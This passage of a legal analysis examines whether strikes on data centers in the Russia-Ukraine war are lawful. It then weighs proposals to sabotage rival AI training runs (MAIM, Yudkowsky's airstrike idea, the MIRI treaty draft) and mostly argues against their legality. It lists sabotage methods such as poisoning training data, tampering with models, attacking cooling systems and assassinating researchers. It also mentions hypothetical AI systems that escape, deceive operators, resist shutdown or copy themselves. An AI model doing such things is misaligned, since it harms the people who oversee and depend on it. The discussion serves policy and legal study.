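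Lawyers cited in the same account say that running propaganda bots is not enough to make a data center a lawful target. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of the Serbian broadcaster took a similar view of propaganda. Ukraine could answer that a campaign against mobilization is different, because an army short of recruits fights worse. That argument is better than the one about toxicity, but the campaign's effect depends on what thousands of readers decide to do, and nobody has shown that the effect was large. Ukraine would have a stronger case for attacking a server that sent false orders to its units.

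Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at RUSI, told Politico that the Ukrainian attacks probably violate international humanitarian law. On the public evidence, this seems right for the Yandex sites, and Russia's strikes on commercial providers in Kyiv seem no easier to justify. Either government may have intelligence that would change the answer for a particular building. If the Sberbank site was unfinished, destroying it interrupted few or no services, so proportionality would have been easier to satisfy, but Ukraine would still have needed evidence of a planned military use. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the legal questions raised by both sides' attacks.

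### Retaliation in kind

When asked about Sasovo on October 8, Zelensky said that Russia had been striking Ukrainian data centers and that "we always respond in kind". A senior official anonymously told Politico that Ukraine had wanted to show the Russians it could do the same to them.

A retaliatory motive does not make an otherwise lawful attack unlawful. If the Russian army was running its logistics from Sasovo, Ukraine could bomb the site within the usual limits, even in retaliation for the attack on Kyiv's servers. Zelensky's remark matters only if the site was civilian, because Ukraine would then need a rule that allows a state to attack civilian objects in return for attacks on its own.

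Customary law once allowed reprisals for serious violations, but only under strict conditions. The state had to try other remedies first, keep its response proportionate to the violation, make the decision at a high level and stop when the enemy complied with the law again. A government claiming this right would normally tell the enemy what it had to do to end the reprisals, but Zelensky's remarks on October 8 contained no such demand.

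The Protocol's ban on reprisals against civilian objects binds both Russia and Ukraine, as Just Security notes. Because both have accepted the treaty, neither can rely on American doubts about the customary rule. Britain joined the Protocol with a statement reserving a limited right of reprisal if an enemy made serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians, but neither Russia nor Ukraine made a similar reservation.

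There is a serious argument against the ban. Ukraine cannot get a binding decision against Russia from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The arrest warrants over attacks on Ukraine's power grid did not stop Russia from attacking infrastructure. A government in that position may think that only the threat of equal damage will protect its cities, and that the ban leaves the side that obeys it worse off.

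However, a reprisal against a civilian data center mostly harms shopkeepers, patients and app users who had no part in the decision to bomb Kyiv. It is also doubtful that reprisals make the other side comply with the law. After Ukraine struck the warehouses of Russian online retailers, Russia struck those of Ukrainian ones. The attacks then spread to data centers, and Russia kept attacking them after October. Each side can describe its latest strike as a response to the one before, so a right of reprisal would soon permit both to attack civilian objects.

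Ukraine is also free to respond in ways that do not depend on this right. It can attack the drone factories and launch sites that Russia uses to strike Kyiv, support prosecutions, and seek tighter sanctions on server parts. These measures may not be enough, but Ukraine gave up the right by joining the Protocol and does not regain it because the alternatives are weak.

### Attacking the enemy's revenue

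Part of the case for Ukraine's campaign is that it damages Russia's economy. Yandex and Sberbank process payments, support online trade and pay taxes, and the Russian state spends part of its tax revenue on the war. Lawyers have argued for decades, mostly about oil, over whether this kind of link to a war is enough to make something a lawful target.

Lawyers distinguish three kinds of contribution to a war. A missile battery is war-fighting, a factory that makes its missiles is war-supporting, and a business that merely earns money for the government is war-sustaining. Nearly all states accept that the first two can be military objectives. In the US view, a war-sustaining object can also be one if its contribution is effective and destroying it offers a definite advantage. Most states and the ICRC reject this extension.

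American lawyers often cite the US Civil War, in which Union forces destroyed cotton because the Confederacy sold it abroad to buy weapons. From 2015 the US-led coalition used similar reasoning to justify bombing the Islamic State's oil business and cash stores. The argument is somewhat persuasive when a government depends on one product. Burning cotton in a warehouse may keep as many rifles from the front as bombing a rifle factory, and it may kill fewer people.

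The objection to the US view is that the same tax payment may fund a missile or a teacher's salary, and a government that loses one source of income can borrow or cut other spending. Almost every business in a country at war pays taxes, so if revenue were enough, farms and cinemas could become lawful targets. Defenders of the US view would say that a cinema contributes too little to count, but they have not said how much is enough, and a rule meant to separate military from civilian objects should not depend on an estimate of the enemy's budget.

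Ukraine's strikes on Russian oil have revived the dispute. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* reports that a UN official implied to the Security Council that the Moscow refinery was a protected civilian object. Noone (2025), in *International Humanitarian Law in Focus*, sharply distinguishes, both legally and morally, Ukraine's attacks on refineries and chemical plants, which he says sustain Russia's war effort, from Russia's bombardment of the power and heating systems that keep Ukrainians warm.

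Noone's distinction is persuasive for a refinery that makes fuel for tanks and aircraft, because such a refinery is war-supporting and qualifies as a military objective without any theory about revenue. An export terminal whose oil goes only to foreign buyers is a harder case, because it qualifies only under the US view.

A commercial data center has a weaker link to the war than either. Oil and gas have long provided a large share of the Russian government's income, and one technology company provides far less. Losing a few weeks of taxi fares would hardly change what Russia can spend on missiles, so the attack might fail even the American test. The United States does not seem to have given Ukraine unlimited permission to attack on this basis. Just Security notes that a senior Pentagon official told Congress in 2024 that the United States had raised the targeting of critical infrastructure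 with Ukraine.

The same distinction can also make a data center a target. If a missile designer runs simulations on rented Yandex servers, those servers are being used to help make a weapon. Ukraine would then have a war-supporting target, regardless of how much Yandex earned from the contract.

### Is slowing Russian AI a military advantage?

Yandex said in 2021 that Sasovo held two of its three supercomputers built around Nvidia's A100 processors, which it uses to train its YandexGPT models. It would not say whether the fire had damaged them. Russia has struggled to buy advanced chips since 2022, so any that Yandex lost would be slow and expensive to replace.

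Mint describes the strikes' long-term effect on Russian AI as uncertain. Sberbank, which develops the rival model GigaChat, says Russian developers lag six to nine months behind American and Chinese ones. According to Kurir, Yandex's head of AI development had complained the year before that the company could not get enough electricity to expand. The attacks made these problems worse, but the companies would have had them anyway.

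If the strikes did delay the next YandexGPT by six months, whether that delay was a military advantage depends on how the Russian army would have used the model.

If the Russian army already uses a Yandex model to translate intercepted radio messages, the servers running it contribute to military action. The computers training the next version do not yet contribute, but they could still qualify as military objectives under the purpose criterion if Ukraine had good evidence that the army meant to adopt that version. Delaying it would then offer a definite military advantage, at least if the improvement mattered and the war was likely to last long enough for the army to use it.

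If the model is meant for search, shopping and office work, the army might still adopt it later, but the definition of a military objective excludes that kind of speculation. Almost any good general-purpose model could help a military staff write reports or sort photographs. A supporter of the strikes could compare advanced computing to steel, which both civilians and armies need, and reasonably predict that a country at war will eventually put its best AI to military use. But the same reasoning would allow an attacker to bomb a university's engineering department because its graduates may one day design weapons.

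Weakening an enemy's technology industry for the long term is also an economic aim unless the attacker can connect it to military operations. Ukraine understandably wants Russia to be technologically weaker in 2030, but the law requires a more definite advantage than that to justify an attack.

Russia's shortage of computing capacity makes it harder to weigh a strike's military advantage against the harm to civilians. Sources in the Russian industry estimate that customers already use nearly 90 percent of the country's cloud capacity, according to TechRadar. If a strike hit a training site that served the army, engineers would therefore need longer to resume the work elsewhere than in a country with plenty of spare processors, and the longer delay would increase the military advantage. But if Yandex took servers away from hospitals or shops to continue the training, civilians would be harmed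 more too. An attacker that counts the longer delay as a military advantage should also count any foreseeable harm to civilians from the shortage.

### What the defending government must do

Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires a government that expects attacks to try, as far as feasible, to move civilians and civilian objects under its control away from military objectives. The article also has rules on siting and protection. UNIDIR points to the defender's duty of precaution in its analysis of data centers, and *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) is about the same duty.

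#### Separating military from civilian computing

The most useful precaution is to keep the army's computing out of buildings that civilians depend on, and preferably to give it separate substations and cooling plants as well. Buzatu warns that civilians are exposed when armed forces put their work in shared commercial clouds. Cloud software can hide an army's files from a bank on the same server, but it can't protect the bank's files when a drone hits the building.

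Completely separating military from civilian computing may not be feasible. Large cloud providers offer computing that few armies could build for themselves, and Ukraine had to improvise during the war. A government can still decide which military work to separate first. Command systems and targeting software are much more likely to attract an attack than payroll records, so it makes sense to start by moving them out of buildings full of hospital data.

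Separating the army's computers from civilian ones makes them easier for the enemy to find, so some commanders will prefer to hide them among the computers of thousands of commercial customers. Deliberately using civilians as cover is unlawful. Even without that intention, a government breaches Article 58 if it ignores a feasible alternative.

#### Siting and physical protection

A new military data center should be built away from homes and from civilian services that share its power supply. Sasovo raises the reverse problem, because Yandex put its servers on the grounds of a plant that supplies the defense industry. If the plant was a military objective, Russia should have tried, where feasible, to keep an important civilian data center away from it.

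Operators can also reduce the damage by building screens around generators and ventilation units and hanging netting overhead, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, an industry body, told *Scientific American*. Operators generally may not jam or shoot down drones without official permission, so the state has to provide air defense or authorize others to do it. Ukraine is moving some of its digital infrastructure underground. In October Russia's digital ministry circulated advice on protecting data centers. The advice favors sheltered sites for critical systems. Industry sources told *Kommersant* that the cost of protection could raise prices by about 10 percent (EconoTimes' *Russia Circulates Data Center Defense Guidance After Drone Strikes* (2026)).

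#### Backups

MiroHost lost its building in Kyiv but kept serving most of its customers because it had capacity abroad. Many of Yandex's customers lost service. The owner of one dating app could not reach his backup database because it was also in Yandex Cloud.

Government policy helps explain the difference. DIESL argues that Russia's pursuit of digital sovereignty, together with Western sanctions, concentrated its critical systems in domestic data centers and left it more exposed than Ukraine. Russian law requires companies to keep certain data in the country, and officials have pressed them to use Russian hosting. These laws can serve legitimate aims, such as protecting records from foreign spies, and do not automatically breach Article 58. But once strikes on data centers are predictable, a government should at least consider whether to let hospitals and other essential services keep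 encrypted copies of their data abroad.

Some Russian companies have begun moving work to Kazakhstan, and officials have also considered Belarus for AI computing. Moving civilian backups abroad protects civilians, but hosting military work could draw the host country into the war, as Iran's strikes in the Gulf suggest.

#### Planning before a war

Article 58 is addressed to the parties to a conflict, so it probably does not bind a government in peacetime. Yet most of the important decisions are made years before a war. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations told *Scientific American* that data centers cannot be moved. The precautions that are feasible in the first week of a war therefore depend on whether somebody has already built a second site, copied the hospital records and written a contract that keeps military customers in a separate building.

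International law places these duties on states, but companies own most data centers, so a government has to act through permits, procurement rules and regulation. The simplest step may be a clause in its military cloud contracts that forbids the provider from running military work in a building that also serves hospitals.

#### When the defender fails

Suppose Russia did put a military command system in the basement of a data center that also ran ambulance dispatch for Vladimir, even though Russia had an empty bunker available. Russia would have breached its duty to the people of Vladimir. The command system would still make the data center a military objective, and Ukraine could lawfully attack it if the expected civilian harm was not excessive.

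But Ukraine still had to include the patients in its assessment, even if Russia had endangered them. Under Article 51(8) of the Protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations to civilians, including the duty to take precautions. If cutting the command system's separate cable or a cyber operation would disable it about as well as a bomb, Ukraine would have to choose the method that kept the ambulances running.

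## Proposals to sabotage a rival's AI training run in peacetime

Some strategists expect states to sabotage rivals' AI projects in peacetime, before a rival can build a system powerful enough to dominate everyone else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed the best-known version of this idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Russia and Ukraine were already at war when they began bombing each other's data centers, but a peacetime saboteur can't cite an existing conflict, so it needs a legal basis for the sabotage itself.

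### The MAIM thesis

Dan Hendrycks, director of the U.S.-based Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence before it succeeded, because they would fear for their survival if the rival alone had it. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Governments that expected sabotage might not race for dominance in the first place.

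The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, however, the sabotage comes before any attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. A recursion might give one state a lead nobody could close or produce a system nobody could control.

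Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of measures that a worried state might take:

1. Its spies gather details of the rival's project.
2. Its hackers, or insiders it has recruited, secretly tamper with the training data or the model so that the finished system performs poorly.
3. Its hackers openly attack the data center's cooling system or the power plants that supply it.
4. Its missiles or aircraft destroy the data center.
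5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think the fourth step would probably be unnecessary. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds other measures, including assassinating leading researchers, hiring criminals to cut cables, and detonating nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the United States.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks. Their paper discusses law only in connection with the duties AI agents should have, and does not address the UN Charter. Hendrycks and Khoja come closer to a legal argument when they call the threat of sabotage self-defense, but do not identify the armed attack that would justify it.

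Delaney separates the prediction that states will behave as MAIM describes from the recommendation that they should. He gives about a 25 percent chance that sabotage, or the fear of it, will delay AI development by at least six months. A forecast that China will bomb American data centers can be correct even if the bombing would be illegal, but a government that adopts MAIM as its policy has to ask whether it can legally carry it out.

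International lawyers have written little about this kind of sabotage. One exception, a chapter on cyber operations against China's AI development, concludes that some of these operations would not violate the ban on the use of force (abstract on the law blog barnoldlaw, 2023). The other proposed measures have to be judged under general rules that states developed for other purposes.

### Espionage, intervention and force

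No general rule of international law forbids peacetime espionage. Spies usually break the domestic law of the country they spy on, and sending agents across its border may violate its sovereignty, but governments everywhere spy. Copying a rival's model is espionage if it leaves the original working.

Tampering with the model is legally riskier. Most states that have published a position say that a cyber operation can violate another state's sovereignty even if it falls well short of a use of force. Britain does not accept a separate rule of this kind in cyberspace. It would ask whether the operation was a prohibited intervention, which means coercing another state in a matter it has the right to decide for itself. Whether to develop AI is such a matter unless the state has agreed otherwise by treaty.

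What counts as coercion is less clear. Suppose hackers from state A poison the training data of state B's national AI project, and B's engineers conclude that their design was bad. On one view, A has not coerced B, because B's government never felt pressure to change its policy. On another, A has coerced B by taking away its control over that policy. According to the chapter abstract on barnoldlaw, whether sabotage counts as prohibited intervention depends on how the saboteur uses its cyber tools.

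This is a problem for MAIM, because a secret operation cannot deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to signal their discomfort through escalating measures to persuade the rival to take a less risky path. If A follows this advice, it is openly trying to change B's decisions, and B will find it much easier to show coercion.

Physical sabotage by secret agents is at least a violation of sovereignty. In 1985 French agents sank the Rainbow Warrior, a Greenpeace ship, in a New Zealand harbor, killing a photographer. The UN Secretary-General ruled that France had to apologize and pay New Zealand $7 million. A state that hired criminals to carry out the sabotage would still be responsible, because the law treats acts committed on a state's instructions as the state's own. Assassinating a researcher may also count as a use of force. Britain called Russia's 2018 poisoning of a former spy in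 Salisbury an unlawful use of force.

A missile strike that destroyed a large data center would almost certainly be grave enough to count as an armed attack, and a nuclear explosion that disabled a country's electronics would count under any definition.

### When hacking counts as force

Lawyers usually decide whether a cyber operation is a use of force by comparing its scale and effects with those of a conventional attack. The standard example is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that wrecked about 1,000 uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Reports attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither acknowledged it. The Tallinn Manual reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack.

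By that standard, A uses force if its hackers disable a data center's cooling and safety systems so that thousands of processors overheat and fail permanently, since a small bomb could have done the same damage. If the processors shut down safely and restart the next morning, A has probably not used force. If the hackers attack a power plant instead, any injuries from the blackout also count toward the scale of the operation.

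Deleting a model is harder to classify because the machines still work afterwards. Most governments look first for death, injury or physical damage, and on that approach the deletion is not a use of force, even if the model cost a billion dollars to train. However, France does not rule out that an operation without physical effects could be a use of force, and the Netherlands says the same of an operation with very serious financial or economic consequences.

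Most governments would probably not treat deleting a rival's model as a use of force, unless people were relying on the model for their safety. If economic loss were enough, trade embargoes could also count as force, and the states that drafted the UN Charter rejected a Brazilian proposal to extend its ban on force to economic measures. There is still a reasonable argument for counting economic loss, since a state might prefer losing a building to losing the model inside it. But if its engineers have a recent copy, the deletion may delay them by only a few days.

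Secret sabotage could also injure people much later. Suppose A plants a flaw in a model, B's hospitals adopt the model, and patients receive the wrong drugs. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes whether the harm would have happened without A's conduct from whether the connection is direct and foreseeable enough to make A responsible. On the second question, A would have a strong argument against responsibility if it had tampered with a research model that nobody planned to use in medicine, but a weak one if its spies knew about the hospital contract.

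A state that sabotages an American project takes an extra risk, because the United States does not accept that a use of force must be grave to count as an armed attack. It might therefore claim a right to respond with missile strikes to sabotage that burned out processors.

### Threatening sabotage

In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that if using force in a given case would be illegal, threatening to use it would be illegal too. A standing threat to bomb any rival that attempts an intelligence recursion is therefore lawful only if the bombing would be. The Security Council's resolution on the Osirak raid called on Israel to refrain from threatening such attacks as well as from carrying them out.

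Supporters of MAIM need the threat to be public. According to the TIME op-ed *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the United States "must make clear" its position on rivals' destabilizing AI projects. A warning limited to cyber operations below the level of force would not be a threat of force, though it might still be a coercive intervention. Hendrycks and Khoja also see value in strategic ambiguity. A vague warning is harder to condemn as a threat of force, but a court could still consider what the government had built and rehearsed.

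### A rival that seeks military dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "preventive sabotage", and political scientists also use "preventive", as in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The word is a poor choice for anyone claiming self-defense, because preventive force is the kind with the weakest legal support. A government would do better to rely on the last-window reading of imminence and its five questions about capability, intent, evidence, alternatives and timing.

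Suppose State A's spies report that State B has begun its largest AI training run so far, under military guard, and that AI systems now do most of the research there. B's leaders have boasted that the result will make their country permanently superior. A wants to bomb the data center where the training is taking place.

To justify sabotaging B's training run, state A must first explain how the finished model would enable B to carry out an armed attack. Tests in which an earlier version broke into well-protected power grids would help show this, as would contracts to put the new model in control of weapons, but the number of processors would not. Delaney points out that there is no single point at which an AI system becomes a superintelligence, and that even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralize every nuclear weapon. The nuclear cases mostly weaken A's argument about capability,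 because many lawyers rejected Israel's claim of an imminent threat even though Iran already had highly enriched uranium. A's argument may be stronger than Israel's in one respect, since Iran would still have had to build a warhead, whereas B might be able to attack computer networks with its model on the day training ends.

The evidence of intent is much weaker. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. That may be true, but a state can be untrustworthy without having decided to attack. A would need evidence such as an order from B's government to disable A's air defenses once the model was ready. Milanovic was not persuaded that Iran was committed to a nuclear attack on Israel, even though Iran had openly threatened Israel, and a boast about technological superiority is weaker evidence than those threats. If a private company is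 training the model, A must also show that B's government intends to use it as a weapon.

A's information may also be poor, since satellite pictures of a data center do not show what its processors are computing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* discusses how hard it is for rivals to follow each other's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead states to escalate too early or by mistake, though they blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM. Delaney thinks China could follow American projects fairly closely because the developers' security is weak, but he adds that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than spying on it. A's claim of self-defense depends on such a prediction.

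Hendrycks and Khoja write that states would disrupt any project they perceive as an imminent threat. Legally, perceiving a threat is not enough to justify using force. In the Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective" and did not leave it to the judgment of the state using force.

A would then have to explain why nothing short of bombing would work. It could instead improve its own AI systems, strengthen its defenses, negotiate or go to the Security Council. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, have proposed other options. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose deterring conflict by making the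 AI ecosystem more resilient. A may skip measures that it reasonably expects to fail, but after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, even the United States faulted Israel for not exhausting diplomacy.

The MAIM ladder weakens the case for bombing because it includes cyber sabotage. If hackers could stop the training run by shutting down the cooling system, destroying the building would be unnecessary. A could try cyber sabotage first and cite its failure as proof that it had no other choice. But if the failed operation was an armed attack, B would already have the right to defend itself.

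A's argument about timing is that B can copy a finished model elsewhere. Its strength depends partly on how fast an intelligence recursion would be. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, their critic David Abecassis suggests it could take only days or weeks, while they think most projections give months to years. If it takes months or years, A has time to negotiate and can still act before the model is finished, but if it takes days or weeks, A might have to act before it can check its spies' reports.

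The nuclear cases also weaken A's argument, because neither Iraq nor Iran gave up its nuclear program after the first strike. B could likewise restart training from a saved copy at a better-protected site. And if A has nuclear weapons, it may be able to deter an attack even after B finishes the model.

On these facts A has no right to bomb, mainly because there is no evidence that B has decided to attack. The answer might change if A intercepted B's plan to use the finished model to blind A's early-warning system and then launch missiles. Under the last-window reading, A would then have a serious claim to destroy the data center during training if no milder measure would work, but under the stricter readings it would still have to wait until the attack was about to begin or had begun.

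### Is a bid for dominance an act of war?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, criticized MAIM soon after the proposal was published. Hendrycks and Khoja quote its description of threatened sabotage as "unilateral and coercive" and reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". On this view, sabotage would be a proportionate way to preserve a balance of power.

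The UN Charter allows a state to defend itself against an armed attack, and does not use the old phrase "act of war." Becoming stronger than one's neighbors is not an armed attack. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice said that no rule limits a state's armaments except those the state has accepted. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this did not give the Soviet Union a legal right to bomb American weapons laboratories.

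Hendrycks and Khoja have a better argument if superintelligence would let its owner disarm every other state, because a victim that waited might then have no means of self-defense left. Their supporters could also cite the court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the judges could not decide whether using such weapons would be unlawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence", with the survival of the state at stake. But that uncertainty was about which weapons a state may use when it has a right to defend itself, so it does not mean that a threat to survival creates the right before an attack is imminent.

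It is also uncertain whether one state could gain such an advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Delaney and Wildeford, who criticizes MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt it because American and Chinese capabilities are probably only months apart. But Delaney puts the chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment at about 70 percent. Even if China does expect this, that is not evidence that the United States plans to attack.

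If B announced that it would use the finished model to overthrow A's government by force, the announcement would be an unlawful threat of force, and A could complain to the Security Council or take non-forcible measures in response. A still could not bomb B unless an armed attack was at least imminent.

The RAND criticism is also imprecise as a legal objection, since self-defense can be both unilateral and coercive. But it is still the stronger position, because a state that attacks first has to justify doing so. Lubin (2025) argues in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that international law concentrates on starting and fighting wars and neglects military preparations in peacetime. This gap is real and is a good reason to negotiate rules on military AI, but it does not entitle a government to bomb the preparations it finds most threatening.

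### A developer that may lose control

Now suppose B has no hostile plans, but A's scientists believe B's engineers will lose control of the system they are training. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even B's allies would be justified in worrying, because the system would endanger them too. This danger does not depend on B's intentions, so A no longer needs evidence of them, which was one of the largest gaps in its case. But A also loses its best claim to self-defense, because nobody is planning to attack it.

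Lawyers disagree about whether an armed attack has to be intentional. In the Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice considered whether Iran had specifically aimed at American ships, which suggests that intention can matter. When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022, Pakistan protested and demanded a joint inquiry. *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* (Buchan, 2026) examines intention and causation in cases involving AI.

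If an escaped system began shutting down A's power grid, A could argue that an armed attack was under way, whatever B had intended. A would then have to show that destroying B's data center would stop the attack, which might not be true if the system had copied itself elsewhere. Before any escape, A could point only to the risk of an accident, and it would get little support from the nuclear cases, which were mainly about hostile states having nuclear weapons.

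The Security Council has more freedom to act than a state that fears a rival's training run, because the Council can act even when there is no aggressor. In 2014, for example, it described the Ebola epidemic in West Africa as a threat to the peace. A Council order to halt the training run seems to be the most suitable response to the danger, but the rival or one of its allies may be able to veto it.

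### Necessity as an excuse

International law also recognizes a plea of necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation in an emergency even if the other state has done nothing wrong. This plea is separate from the requirement that self-defense be necessary. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility allow the plea only if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. A state that helped create the emergency cannot invoke the plea.

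The Torrey Canyon case gives some support to a state that fears an AI accident. In 1967 the Liberian-flagged tanker ran aground off the English coast, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before more reached the beaches. No state protested, and the Commission cites the case as an example of necessity. But Britain had tried to salvage the ship first, and the ship was outside any country's territory, whereas B's data center would be on B's territory and B would want to keep it.

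A may again lack the evidence it needs. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea that it had abandoned the project to prevent an environmental disaster. The judges said that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but that fear of a possible peril is not enough. The Commission accepts some scientific uncertainty, as long as the available evidence clearly establishes the peril. A would therefore need more than a general warning that advanced AI may be dangerous. Records showing that B's system had escaped its test environment, deceived its operators and resisted shutdown would be much stronger evidence, especially if independent experts confirmed them.

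If A is also training a similar system with similar methods, B could say that A helped cause the race that made everyone cut corners. This objection would probably defeat a plea of necessity by a government that sabotaged its rival's training run and continued its own.

Even with excellent evidence, a state cannot plead necessity to excuse aggression, because necessity never excuses a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart. Some lawyers would allow the plea for minor uses of force, arguing that only the ban on serious ones is peremptory, but bombing a national AI project would be hard to describe as minor. The plea fits a cyber operation that pauses the training run while governments talk, though the attacking state might still owe its rival compensation for the delay.

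### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state commits to make another state stop breaking international law. Unlike self-defense, it does not require an armed attack, but the other state must already have committed a breach. Training a powerful model is not in itself a breach, so a state that wanted to justify sabotage this way would have to identify some other breach by its rival.

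A's most promising argument against a dangerous training run rests on the duty to take reasonable care to prevent significant harm to other countries, which international courts have applied mostly to pollution. A could argue that B breaches this duty if it trains a system that may escape and neither assesses the risk nor informs its neighbors. The argument is untested, and B would answer that pollution crosses borders in ways that scientists can measure. A's argument is still more plausible than calling the training run an armed attack.

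If A can show that B broke international law, it must normally call on B to comply and offer to negotiate before acting, although it may take urgent measures to protect its rights. Its response must be proportionate, and as far as possible B must be able to resume normal activity once it complies. Encrypting B's model and promising to hand over the key after a safety review might meet these conditions, but deleting the only copy would not. Most importantly, countermeasures may not involve force. This rules out missiles, and probably also an attack on the cooling system that permanently destroys the processors.

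### Could practice change the law?

Hendrycks and Khoja expect that "norms will adapt to strategic realities". They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and think states will come to accept the disruption of superintelligence projects as they understand the danger. Political attitudes may well change this way. Delaney notes that cyberattacks are already normal, while strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current rules and norms.

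New attitudes among strategists would not be enough to change the law. The ban on aggression is peremptory, so only a new norm of the same rank could displace it, and neither the Osirak raid nor the strikes on Iran produced one.

MAIM would be especially unlikely to produce such a norm if states practiced it in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja say it can work even when nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. But a state that hides its role makes no legal claim for other states to accept or reject, as when Israel stayed silent about al-Kibar. It also cannot make the report to the Security Council that Article 51 requires when a state acts in self-defense.

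Relaxing the imminence requirement has some academic support. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard (2022) would let AI systems authorize self-defense against grave threats that are not yet imminent. However, they are writing about AI systems that decide whether to use force, not about attacks on AI projects, and they call their position "highly provocative" in the abstract.

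Governments would also have to accept that others could use the new right against them. If the United States claimed that it could bomb a Chinese data center to prevent an intelligence recursion, China could claim the same right over data centers in Texas. The states with the most advanced AI projects would have the most to lose, and several of them are powerful enough to block a change in the law. A state could instead agree in advance, by treaty, to let others act against its AI projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that takes this approach.

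## Proposals to enforce an AI treaty by force

Some researchers want a worldwide ban on training the most powerful AI models, and would let states bomb data centers used to violate it. A treaty can easily ban this training for the states that join, but making the bombing lawful is much harder. If the host government objects and there is no armed attack to repel, the only secure legal basis for the bombing is authorization by the UN Security Council.

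### Yudkowsky's article in Time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, believes that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. In Time magazine in March 2023, he called on governments to agree to shut down the large clusters of AI chips, cap the computing power that anyone may use for training, and track every chip sold. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

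Critics accused Yudkowsky of inciting violence. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he answers that he meant conventional strikes by states after diplomacy had failed. He rejects attacks by individuals, partly because other companies would carry on. He wants governments to announce the rule in advance so that the force is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". In his example, North Korea builds a data center with stolen chips. The United States and China tell North Korea to shut it down and, if North Korea refuses, destroy the data center, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation.

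Yudkowsky calls such airstrikes lawful force, and he is right that they differ from a truck bomb. But a clear warning does not make a state's airstrike lawful under the UN Charter. The Security Council condemned Israel for the Osirak raid even though Iraq could have avoided it by dismantling its reactor. The warning may itself be an unlawful threat of force.

### The MIRI draft

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a full treaty text with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. That is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that MIRI considered near the state of the art in August 2025. Members would keep all but their smallest clusters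 of AI chips at declared sites open to foreign inspectors. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus.

Article XII allows any member to take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that a state, whether a member or not, is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement or is about to. That member may sabotage the project with a cyber operation, seize chips or use military force to destroy AI hardware. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must also publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for regime change. The other members promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression.

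The draft makes it fairly easy for a member to justify a strike. Under Article II, members assume that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is aiming at superintelligence, so the attacker can count computing operations instead of proving intent. The attacker also does not need the Executive Council's approval beforehand. The Council reviews the strike later, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

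The emergency exception could also be used often. An accused member has five days to explain itself, but a data center with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their rated speed could exceed the training limit in under three days. A run far above the limit would take longer, leaving more time for inspection.

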